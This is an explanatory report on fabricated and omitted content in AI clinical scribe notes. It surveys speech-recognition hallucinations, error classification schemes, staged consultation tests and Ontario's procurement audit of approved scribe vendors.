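# Fabricated content in AI clinical scribes and how health systems detect it

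## How AI scribes write notes and how their errors are classified

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, digital scribe or ambient voice technology, is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft, and this review is the main safeguard against errors. The approved version, called the signed note, stays in the patient's record. Clinicians like these products mainly because they reduce typing. Most of what the products write is accurate, but some drafts contain statements that nothing in the visit supports, such as findings from an examination nobody performed, and some leave out things the patient said.

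The best counts of use come from the United States. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals running Epic, a widely used electronic record system, had adopted ambient AI. A news release from the researchers' institution, the Rollins School of Public Health at Emory University, puts the figure at 62% of 2,784 hospitals by 2025. Surveys of doctors give lower figures because a hospital can adopt a tool that many of its doctors ignore. Doximity, a company that runs an online network for physicians, found that 29% of those it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20% the previous April. The evidence for England comes from interviews. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) followed a National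 Health Service pilot in two Midlands counties during 2025. It reported that many clinicians were already using scribes informally and pasting the output into the record by hand, a kind of use that official figures could easily miss.

### From the conversation to the transcript

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, divides AI scribing into five steps. A microphone picks up the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript with each speaker labelled. A large language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews the draft, and the approved text goes into the health record.

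In the English clinics, the clinician asked the patient for consent, started the recording on a desktop computer or a phone, and then mostly stopped typing. Clinicians had to change how they talked, because the scribe could only capture reasoning that they spoke aloud. It also can't capture silent responses, such as a wince or a nod in answer to a question about allergies. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognisers often drop or mistake "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which in a consultation can mean yes and no.

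Speech recognition adds errors of its own. It can attribute the patient's words to the clinician, or the clinician's to the patient. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025, *Beyond human ears*) point to higher error rates for Black patients than for white patients, and O'Kane and colleagues report more errors with non-native English speakers. In a test of ten speech recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records, one changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes.

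The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. It gives every word the same weight, so a low rate can hide serious mistakes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed noise into recordings of 272 simulated consultations and ran each version through the same two-stage pipeline. Mild, steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes with an unsafe score rose from 13.6% to about 27%. In one transcript "hours" became "days", and in another the word "don't" was missing where a patient had said "I don't see" a rash. With other people talking in the background at the same mild level, the unsafe share reached 67%. A language model scored the notes, so the differences between conditions deserve more trust than the absolute levels.

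### Invented text in the Whisper recogniser

A speech recogniser can also write sentences when nobody is speaking. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through it in April and May 2023. The clips came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group without it. The team ran the same clips twice, expecting invented text to change between runs and real speech to be transcribed the same way. Manual review then confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, an average of 1.4% of transcriptions. The method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs, so the true figure was probably higher.

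Of the transcriptions with invented text, 38% included material that the researchers classed as harmful: violence, made-up names or health conditions, or phrases typical of online video hosts. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcriptions for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers, and transcriptions of clips with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain it.

When the team retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. I would put little weight on that comparison because the team had selected clips on which Whisper failed.

 

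The finding came to hospitals' attention in October 2024 through an Associated Press report, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Schellmann had also co-written the Whisper study. More than 30,000 clinicians, according to the report, were using a Whisper-based scribe made by Nabla. The company had tuned the model on medical language and said it was addressing the problem. It also erased the audio, so nobody could compare a transcript with what was said in the visit.

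Later researchers have mostly tested recognisers on audio with no speech in it, where the correct transcript is blank. Whisper still does badly on these tests, but its failure rate varies with the audio and with what counts as a failure. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 failure rate of 40.3% for the large-v3 version. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% on their own test set and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room noise. It produced words for 61.9% of them, and it failed on all 42 if a stray full stop counts as a failure.

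Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model, so it produces likely sentences when the sound gives it little to go on. Retraining can suppress this. One Malay-language version, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of a set of phrases that people really say, compared with 70% for the original model. A scribe using that version would invent less text but miss more real speech. Zolkepli avoided much of this problem by training on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, which reduced the share of silent clips with invented words to 2.4%.

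The problem no longer looks specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text from 25% to 29% of noise-only files. These results show how a pause while a doctor listens to a patient's chest could become a sentence in the transcript. None of these percentages is an error rate for clinical notes, because a visit is mostly speech and a vendor can filter out silence before the audio reaches the recogniser.

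### From the transcript to the signed note and beyond

The language model usually works from the transcript alone, so it cannot distinguish a line invented during transcription from one that was spoken. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes transcription errors as compounding when the note is generated. Comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal an invented line either, because the line appears in both.

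Drafting a note requires judgement about what to include and where to put it. Many scribes use the SOAP format, which has sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found several kinds of failure in drafting. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as though a physical examination had taken place. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash.

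A template with a slot for examination findings seems likely to contribute to fabricated findings, since a model that has learned to complete notes will tend to fill that slot too. This is a guess, because Fox and colleagues examined the products' outputs, not how the products generated them. Cresswell and colleagues found that templates were also hard to develop and validate because general practices and hospital clinics want notes for different purposes and in different formats.

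In the same way, scribes can fill gaps in the audio with invented details. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording missed the patient's answer about allergies, but one scribe's note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who later read that note might withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. Another note listed a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it.

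The clinician then checks the draft, edits it and signs. With a stand-alone scribe, somebody also has to copy the text into the record. According to O'Kane and colleagues, current products can also generate patient letters, referrals and suggested procedure codes from the same recording. Correcting the note will not necessarily correct a letter that has already been sent. Later prescribers also read the medication and allergy lists. Some scribes give the language model access to the existing record, so a false statement in one signed note could influence the next draft. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call scribes a "gateway technology" because what they record shapes the information available to other systems, including other AI tools.

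Wrong words in medical records harmed patients well before language models. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which older dictation software transcribed "normal vascular flow" as "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

### Types of error

Most errors in a note can be classified as fabrications, omissions or alterations. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the visit supports. An omission is clinically relevant information from the visit that the note leaves out. An alteration is something said in the visit that the note records incorrectly, such as a changed dose or a symptom the patient denied but the note lists as present. Most researchers call fabrications "hallucinations", and some also use the word for alterations, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their figures.

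Later audits have used the classification scheme that Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. They designed it to work for any generative AI in healthcare, and tried it on a scribe and on chatbots that answer patients' questions. The scheme first separates the input stage from the output stage, with error types for each. This distinction matters for a scribe because poor audio requires a different remedy from a model that embellishes a good transcript.

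*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) defines four classes of scribe error at the output stage. An omission leaves out key information, and an addition inserts something inappropriate or irrelevant. Wrong output is an incorrect response; the paper's example is a note that linked the wrong test to a contrast agent. Irrelevant or misplaced text is correct but belongs elsewhere in the note or not in it at all. Fox and colleagues used the same four classes as the top level of their audit, with 17 narrower groups underneath.

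Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, built a different scheme for physicians at the University of California, Davis, who checked AI drafts of notes from their own visits. The scheme covers four problems. An accidental inclusion is inaccurate information that came from the visit but that the AI included by accident or attributed to the wrong person. An accidental omission is missing information that the physician would have written down. A hallucination is inaccurate information that nobody discussed. Bias is anything included or left out that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

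A hypothetical phone call shows where the two schemes differ. A woman calls her doctor about a cough. She has twice coughed up a little blood, and she takes 5 mg of ramipril for blood pressure. Her husband has diabetes, and she hopes to be well for her daughter's wedding. English is her second language, and she asks the doctor to repeat one instruction. The doctor orders a chest X-ray. The draft note contains six errors.

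| What happened in the call | What the draft contains | Class in Hose and colleagues | Category in Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has coughed up blood | No mention of blood | Omission | Accidental omission |
| Nobody examines her | "Chest clear on auscultation" | Addition | Hallucination |
| She takes ramipril 5 mg | Ramipril 10 mg | Wrong output | Accidental inclusion or hallucination |
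| Her husband has diabetes | The patient has diabetes | Wrong output | Accidental inclusion |
| She mentions the wedding | Two sentences about the wedding | Irrelevant or misplaced text | No clear place |
| She asks the doctor to repeat an instruction | "Poor historian" | Addition | Bias, and arguably hallucination |

The classifications in the table are interpretations of the published definitions, and a trained reviewer might dispute some of them. The ramipril row is the hardest to classify because the patient discussed the drug but nobody mentioned 10 mg. Two physicians using the form from Davis could reasonably tick different boxes for it, so a hallucination count from that form may include some alterations. The Hose scheme avoids this problem by having a class for wrong output, but its additions class includes irrelevant material that somebody did say as well as fabrications.

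The two schemes also define omissions differently. Biro and colleagues count the loss of "key information", which leaves the reviewer to decide what is key. On the Davis form, physicians judge omissions against what they would have written without the AI, so a doctor who writes short notes should report fewer omissions than a more thorough colleague would from the same draft. Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to spot. A clinician can see an added sentence on the screen but has to remember the visit to notice a missing one, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

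### Severity

Both schemes grade an error's severity, meaning the harm it could do, separately from its type. Hose and colleagues grade clinical significance as low, moderate or high. They rated 55% of the 66 errors in their scribe test as low and 45% as moderate. None were high, compared with a quarter of the chatbot errors. Taylor and colleagues use a scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent harm).

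Their examples show why a single ranking of error types would fail, since scores vary widely within each type. Among drafts with added content, one that included advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave scored 0, while one that included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan, scored 4. Scores for omissions varied as widely, from 1 for a missed discussion of supplements to 5 for a missed CT scan.

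In the hypothetical call, the wedding error would score close to 0. Omitting the blood is much more serious because it is the best reason for the X-ray, and the fabricated finding of a clear chest adds to the harm by reassuring the next doctor who reads the record. Grading each error separately misses this combined effect. The grades also depend on who gives them. At Davis, each physician used their own clinical judgement to grade what could happen if nobody corrected the error. A 5 therefore means that the draft would be dangerous to the patient if the person signing it missed the error.

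## Tests on scripted consultations

A reviewer has to know what happened in a visit to recognise a fabrication in the note. This is often impossible after an ordinary appointment, because the vendor may have erased the audio and the clinician may have forgotten details after seeing other patients. Researchers therefore stage consultations, with actors performing or two people reading a script aloud, and run the same performance through several scribes. Reviewers then compare each draft with the script, a checked transcript or a list of facts that a good note should contain. Because every product gets the same words, differences between the drafts come from the products rather than the patients.

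### Counting the errors

Biro and colleagues recorded 11 real outpatient visits in specialties including oncology and urgent care, and a senior physician edited the transcripts into scripts. A researcher then read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's, with one of two commercial scribes running. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents marked the errors, and two reviewers sorted them by type.

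Of the 44 drafts, 31 contained errors, for a total of 127. The two products made almost the same number, 66 and 61, but the errors were of different kinds. Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. Much of the difference was irrelevant or misplaced text, which accounted for a quarter of product B's errors and 6% of product A's. A hospital comparing the products on total errors would have seen little difference between them, but product A's users would mostly have to remember what was missing, while product B's would also have to delete clutter.

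The published examples are fairly mild. One draft gave findings from an ear examination without recording which ear. Another described the patient as using a medicine for flare-ups, although the patient had not mentioned any flare-ups for some time. The residents worked without a checklist.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to test five AI scribes, four commercial and one free. They took 14 recorded visits from a training course for human scribes, for which two clinical experts had already listed the key facts. They played each recording on a laptop in a quiet room, with a phone running one of the AI scribes about a foot away.

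On average, the drafts left out or misrecorded 26.3% of the key facts. The free product raised that average with a rate of 46.1%, while the commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%, so about a fifth is a fairer estimate for a paying clinic in these conditions. Only 35.8% of the facts appeared correctly in all five drafts, 4.3% appeared correctly in none, and the remaining 60% appeared correctly in some, depending on the product.

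Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Fabrications were relatively uncommon, but they included invented test results and invented comments on a patient's memory and on whether the patient took medicines as prescribed. A checklist of what belongs in a note is probably better at catching omissions than fabrications, since an invented sentence may not match any item on it.

The team also had professional transcripts of the recordings, so they could trace errors from the products' transcripts to the notes. The four commercial products' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit that might have affected the note, but only 19.5% of those errors reached it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model partly compensates for poor speech recognition. This somewhat eases the concern that errors compound along the pipeline, although many of the medication errors seemed to start with a wrongly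 transcribed drug name.

Two clinicians rated the harm each error could do if it stayed in the note, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average draft had three errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, and the worst had 21. The clinicians' ratings were within one point of each other 98.1% of the time, but one point is a large difference on such a short scale.

Thirteen errors carried a risk of severe harm or death. Nine involved omissions and five involved medicines. Two products left out an aspirin allergy reported by a pregnant woman whose baby was moving less than usual. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, one product omitted the patient's lethargy and another described the patient as alert. In a third case, the draft omitted the patient's Stalevo, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, and replaced entacapone, one of its ingredients, with an anticonvulsant.

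The clinicians judged only one error potentially fatal, and it came from the free product. The patient had pneumonia with sepsis, and the doctor's spoken plan was immediate admission and 4.5 g of piperacillin-tazobactam, an intravenous antibiotic. According to the draft, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. The draft included no drug or dose. This plan would be reasonable for a less sick patient, so a hurried reader might well accept it.

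Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, cleanly separated fabrications from other wrong statements, which neither of the tests above did. They also had doctors grade every error. Actors in a mock general practice in Bristol performed eight consultations, averaging about seven minutes each, for complaints that included headaches, a rash, a panic attack and memory loss. The team fed the same audio to seven commercial scribes and checked each summary against a human-validated transcript. Their "hallucinations" correspond to fabrications, and their "factual inaccuracies" to alterations.

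Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, alterations 8.3% and fabrications 7.8%. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for the best product to six for the worst. The fabrications included a medicine nobody had mentioned, invented diagnoses and a pipe-smoking habit for a non-smoker. In the consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven products added a diagnosis that the clinician had not made, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. That is a common cause of such symptoms, so the addition would be easy to miss.

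Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the team averaged their ratings. The average was 4 or more for 18.8% of fabrications, 17.6% of alterations and 5.3% of omissions. Fabrications were more than three times as likely as omissions to be serious. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors, while fabrications accounted for about 20%.

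Draper and colleagues combined these ratings into an Impact Score. An error with average severity *w* scores e^*w* − e, and a product's total is the sum of its errors' scores. An error rated 2 (negligible) scores 4.67 and one rated 5 (fatal) scores 146, so one fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. The team acknowledges that medicine seldom uses this kind of exponential weighting, and a steeper or flatter curve could change a close ranking. The gaps between products narrowed on this score, which suggests that some of the products with the most errors were making many trivial ones.

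| Test | Material | What reviewers used to find errors | Omissions, as a share of errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 11 scripts, 22 drafts | Residents' judgement | 83% | Additions 4%, wrong output 6%, irrelevant or misplaced 6% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 11 scripts, 22 drafts | Residents' judgement | 54% | Additions 11%, wrong output 10%, irrelevant or misplaced 25% |
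| Anderson and colleagues | 14 recordings, five products | Checklist of key facts | 76% | Wrong or only partly correct, 24% |
| Draper and colleagues | 8 recordings, seven products | Validated transcript | 84% | Fabrications 8%, alterations 8% |

Omissions were clearly the most common type of error under three different methods of finding errors, and this is the most dependable result from this kind of test. The percentages are shares of each test's errors, though, so a product can have a low share of fabrications simply because it leaves out a lot.

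### Scoring the whole note

Other teams have asked reviewers to rate the quality of the whole note, which also captures problems such as rambling or poor organisation. For *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four recorded consultations to six products at a Toronto hospital and rated the results as poor, good or excellent. Three products earned "excellent" for their notes and the other three earned "good", although all six left things out.

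"Excellent" meant strong compared with the other products, and the reviewers were lenient in places. Three products omitted dietary information relevant to one visit, which the reviewers accepted because the details could have been elsewhere in the patient's chart. A reviewer using a strict checklist would have counted three errors. Three products put material in the examination findings section when no examination had taken place. Three products also recorded specific terms inaccurately, in one case changing a Colles fracture, a common wrist break, to a "dog fracture".

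Ha and colleagues also added complications to the audio. All six products ignored typing and rustling paper, but one put material from a spoken interruption into the patient's note. Two others often failed to tell three speakers apart and attributed the third person's statements to the patient, which could easily happen when a relative attends the visit. The recordings came from a public website for doctors preparing for a Canadian family medicine examination, and the team could not rule out that some vendors had trained their products on them, which would have inflated those products' ratings.

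Two tests have taken place at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. For *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) brought 16 specialists to a simulation centre for three days in February 2025. The specialists saw actors playing patients while two scribes recorded simultaneously, and then rated the notes. Some scenarios included an interpreter, a family member or a noisy interruption. The team wanted to stress-test the products before any clinic used them.

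The notes averaged 36.2 out of 50. The specialists complained of fabricated examination findings, and one pointed out that a note listed a patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. A blank field would have prompted the next clinician to ask, but a clinician who reads "none" has no apparent reason to. A neurologist objected that one note was too certain, giving multiple sclerosis as the diagnosis where a specialist would have listed several possibilities. Such a note can mislead without containing anything invented, so a reviewer checking line by line for fabrications might miss the problem.

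The second test, which Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, was the only one to compare AI scribes with people. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the researchers gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which scores notes out of 50 on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination.

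The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) gives average scores of 42.2 for human notes and 34.8 for AI notes for a visit about chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up. The widest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. Reddy, in remarks reported by Melillo, explained that this recording had heavy background noise and that both speakers wore masks. The clinicians could evidently still hear the information they needed in the same audio.

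HealthDay (2026) reported that across all the cases, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5, followed by organisation and usefulness. This fits the high share of omissions in the tests that counted errors. However, a quality score does not show the proportion of each type of error, and one invented allergy might lower the score by only a point or two.

The human writers also had easier conditions than they would in a clinic, since they worked from a recording, with no patient in front of them and no others waiting. But they were not professional scribes, who might have done even better. Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet, reports that each visit had only three human notes, and that the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for particular vendors. A hospital choosing a scribe therefore can't tell from this test whether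 the product it is considering ranked near the top or the bottom.

Comparing scores between tests is less reliable than comparing them within one. Draper and colleagues also had a doctor rate their summaries on a ten-item version of the same instrument, and five of the seven products had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50. Those medians are higher than the averages that Reddy and colleagues report for human-written notes in the three cases above. AI scribes in Bristol are unlikely to have written better notes than American clinicians with a clean recording; the raters probably had different expectations, and the cases probably differed in difficulty. The gap between human and AI notes scored by the same blinded raters is better evidence than any average on its own.

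### From staged visits to ordinary practice

None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary care, because the teams chose cases to cover a range of conditions or to cause difficulty, not to represent typical visits. In the Bristol test, the same seven products made a median of five errors on the rash consultation and zero on the headache consultation. The clinician in the headache case had given a clear diagnosis and plan, while the rash remained unexplained and needed further tests. A clinic that saw mostly undiagnosed problems could expect more errors than one that saw mostly routine ones, even with the same software.

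It is unclear whether scribes perform better or worse in staged tests than in real clinics. Actors speak in turn and rarely wander off the subject, and Biro's team had edited their scripts for clarity. Draper and colleagues think their own rates may slightly understate those in real practice for reasons like these. But Brunner and colleagues, who deliberately made the visits hard, found lower quality than evaluations of scribes in real clinics had reported. The products have also changed since the error counts from Bristol and from Anderson's team, which describe software on the market in the winter of 2024–25 or earlier.

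Small tests are especially likely to miss rare errors. If a product invents a dangerous finding in one note out of 500, the chance of finding at least one such note among 44 drafts is 1 − (499/500)^44, or about 8%. A team that ran a test the size of Biro's a dozen times might well never see one. Even with 142 consultations, as in Fox and colleagues' audit, a team would be more likely than not to miss the error in any one product.

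The tests also stop before the clinician's review. Every draft went to the reviewers unedited, and Anderson and colleagues describe their harm ratings as close to a worst case for that reason. A doctor might have noticed the missing antibiotic or found the aspirin allergy already in the patient's record. In Federal Practitioner, Anderson noted that clinicians commonly edit AI drafts and that the Reddy study did not examine the edited versions either. Staged tests can identify the errors a clinician would need to catch, but not whether clinicians catch them, which Biro and colleagues studied separately by planting errors in AI drafts.

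### Ontario's procurement test

The staged comparison that covered the most products was part of a government purchase. Ontario's Ministry of Health wanted doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians to be able to buy scribes from an approved list. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up the list in consultation with the ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The test would probably have attracted little notice if *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a report by the Auditor General of Ontario, had not examined it in May 2026.

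Supply Ontario sent the same two simulated recordings to every bidder, and the bidders ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors later reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved vendors and found that all 20 had produced at least one kind of inaccuracy.

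Nine of the 20 AI scribes produced notes with fabricated content. Some notes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others said "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, though nobody had discussed either. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

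That last figure has caused some confusion, because the audit's summary chart shows incomplete information for only six vendors, those that missed mental health details, fully or partly, in both tests. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a policy meeting at which the Auditor General presented the findings, gives only the lower figure, as 30%. The better figure for how many products left out something important is 17.

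These are also counts of vendors, which news readers could easily mistake for rates per note. If each vendor returned one note per recording, nine vendors with fabrications could mean anywhere from nine to 18 affected notes out of 40. The 12 wrong drugs may not be independent failures, since one drug name that is hard to make out could cause errors in most of the products. The test shows that these errors were widespread among approved products, but two recordings give little idea of how often a doctor using such a product would encounter them.

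These errors look worse for the vendors because they could have checked the notes before sending them to the evaluators. Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises or systems and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the output, but the audit gives no evidence that any vendor did.

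Accuracy then counted for very little in the decision. Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points, as follows.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
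| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor could earn almost eight times as many points for its presence in Ontario as for the accuracy of its notes, and more than twice as many for agreeing to the contract without changes as for accuracy. A bid needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum on any single criterion. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy.

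The auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future purchases of AI systems, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the first part, saying the weighting was appropriate when the scored criteria were combined with the mandatory ones that bidders had to meet at an earlier stage. This is a weak defence of how the agency assessed accuracy, because bidders met the mandatory criteria by attesting to their own compliance, including on whether their products generated comprehensive notes. The agency agreed to minimum scores, but in its reply it described them as a way to emphasise security and privacy and did not mention accuracy.

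The audit also found that although OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review the draft notes, the approved products were not required to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors add such a confirmation. In response, Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors on whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future purchases. A confirmation button would record that the doctor accepted responsibility for checking the note, but it would not show that the doctor had read it, and people who click through a box 30 times a day may stop noticing it.

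The agency was more accommodating on the remaining recommendations about scribes. In future purchases, it will require vendors to supply the results of bias tests, whereas before they only had to describe their processes. It now requires annual security reports under the current contracts. The auditors asked for mandatory live demonstrations, but the agency will only "consider" holding them.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, argued that Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves was a more significant audit finding than the fabrications. They thought the coverage had focused on the wrong problem. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no independent security audit or certification, and the agency took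 vendors' word that they stored patients' data in Canada. Raza and Spithoff added that the Investigative Journalism Foundation had since found one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who did not exist. The province had assured physicians that the approved products met its requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage.

Raza and Spithoff have a good case on security, where the agency had almost nothing except the vendors' statements. On accuracy, the agency had its own evidence, though imperfect, from clinicians who had read the notes and recorded the problems. But under the scoring system, those findings could do almost nothing to keep a product off the list. Independent verification, the remedy Raza and Spithoff put first, would not have fixed that without a minimum score for accuracy.

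Participants at the C.D. Howe meeting cautioned that the technology was changing quickly and that the findings applied to products in use up to the summer of 2025. The notes are probably older, since the approved list took effect in April 2025. A later national programme, run by Canada Health Infoway, did use vendor testing and live demonstrations in choosing its suppliers. By June 2026, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, clinicians in that programme had used scribes in more than 11.5 million patient encounters.

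## Line-by-line audits and why published error rates disagree

The staged tests that counted errors each covered between 44 and 70 draft notes. In larger audits, doctors or language models have checked several hundred notes line by line, but the results are hard to reconcile. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differed in the software and documents they tested, and also in the unit researchers counted and the rule they gave reviewers. Those last two choices can change the rate severalfold for the same notes.

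### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest figure in that range in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. They assembled 450 notes in 18 sets of 25, changing the instructions or the processing steps between sets. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock57, a British collection of conversations between real clinicians and actors.

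The team recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 a note. Two doctors read each note and marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also read the transcript and marked a clinically relevant sentence as an omission if it was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

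Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The team defined hallucination broadly, and only 82 of the 191 were fabrications. Another 56 reversed a fact from the consultation, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 17% of those omissions were major.

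There were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the hallucination percentage because omissions were measured against transcript sentences and hallucinations against note sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences. Major omissions also outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, although a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was.

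The same errors also sound less worrying when reported per sentence than per note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that a 30-sentence note (close to this audit's average of 29) contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%. For major hallucinations alone, the same calculation gives about 18%.

The errors did not fall independently, though. One set of 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. For that set, GPT-4 had listed the facts in the transcript before writing each note, a step meant to organise the details more precisely. Even if all 25 of those notes were affected and each of the other 137 hallucinations fell in a different note, the total would be 162 of 450 notes, which is also 36%. The calculation that assumes independence therefore gives the highest possible share, and the real share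 was almost certainly lower.

The error rate also varied a great deal with the instructions. The best set that Asgari and colleagues describe had three hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 12% of the notes had one. An early prompt for GPT-4 included the warning that "every decision you take is life or death". A later one left out the warning and added instructions to include all the important denials and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. Major omissions fell from 24 with the early prompt to 10 with the later one, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. The fall in omissions is fairly convincing, but the fall in hallucinations could easily be chance.

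The 1.47% is therefore an average over methods that a company tried and in some cases rejected, not an error rate for any product on sale. Because the 18 sets of 25 account for all 450 notes, the average also seems to include one set that clinicians wrote and another in which the model revised a deliberately flawed note. GPT-4 worked from ready-made transcripts, so the figure leaves out most of the speech-recognition errors that a scribe would make in a clinic.

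### The census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes, using language models instead of doctors to find the errors. They called the audit, published in August 2026, a "census" because they checked every note for every type of error on their list. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they stand to gain if buyers distrust vendors' error rates. They say they used none of the company's products in the audit, and they released their prompts, the verdicts and all the verified findings. They withheld the notes and the names of the products, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

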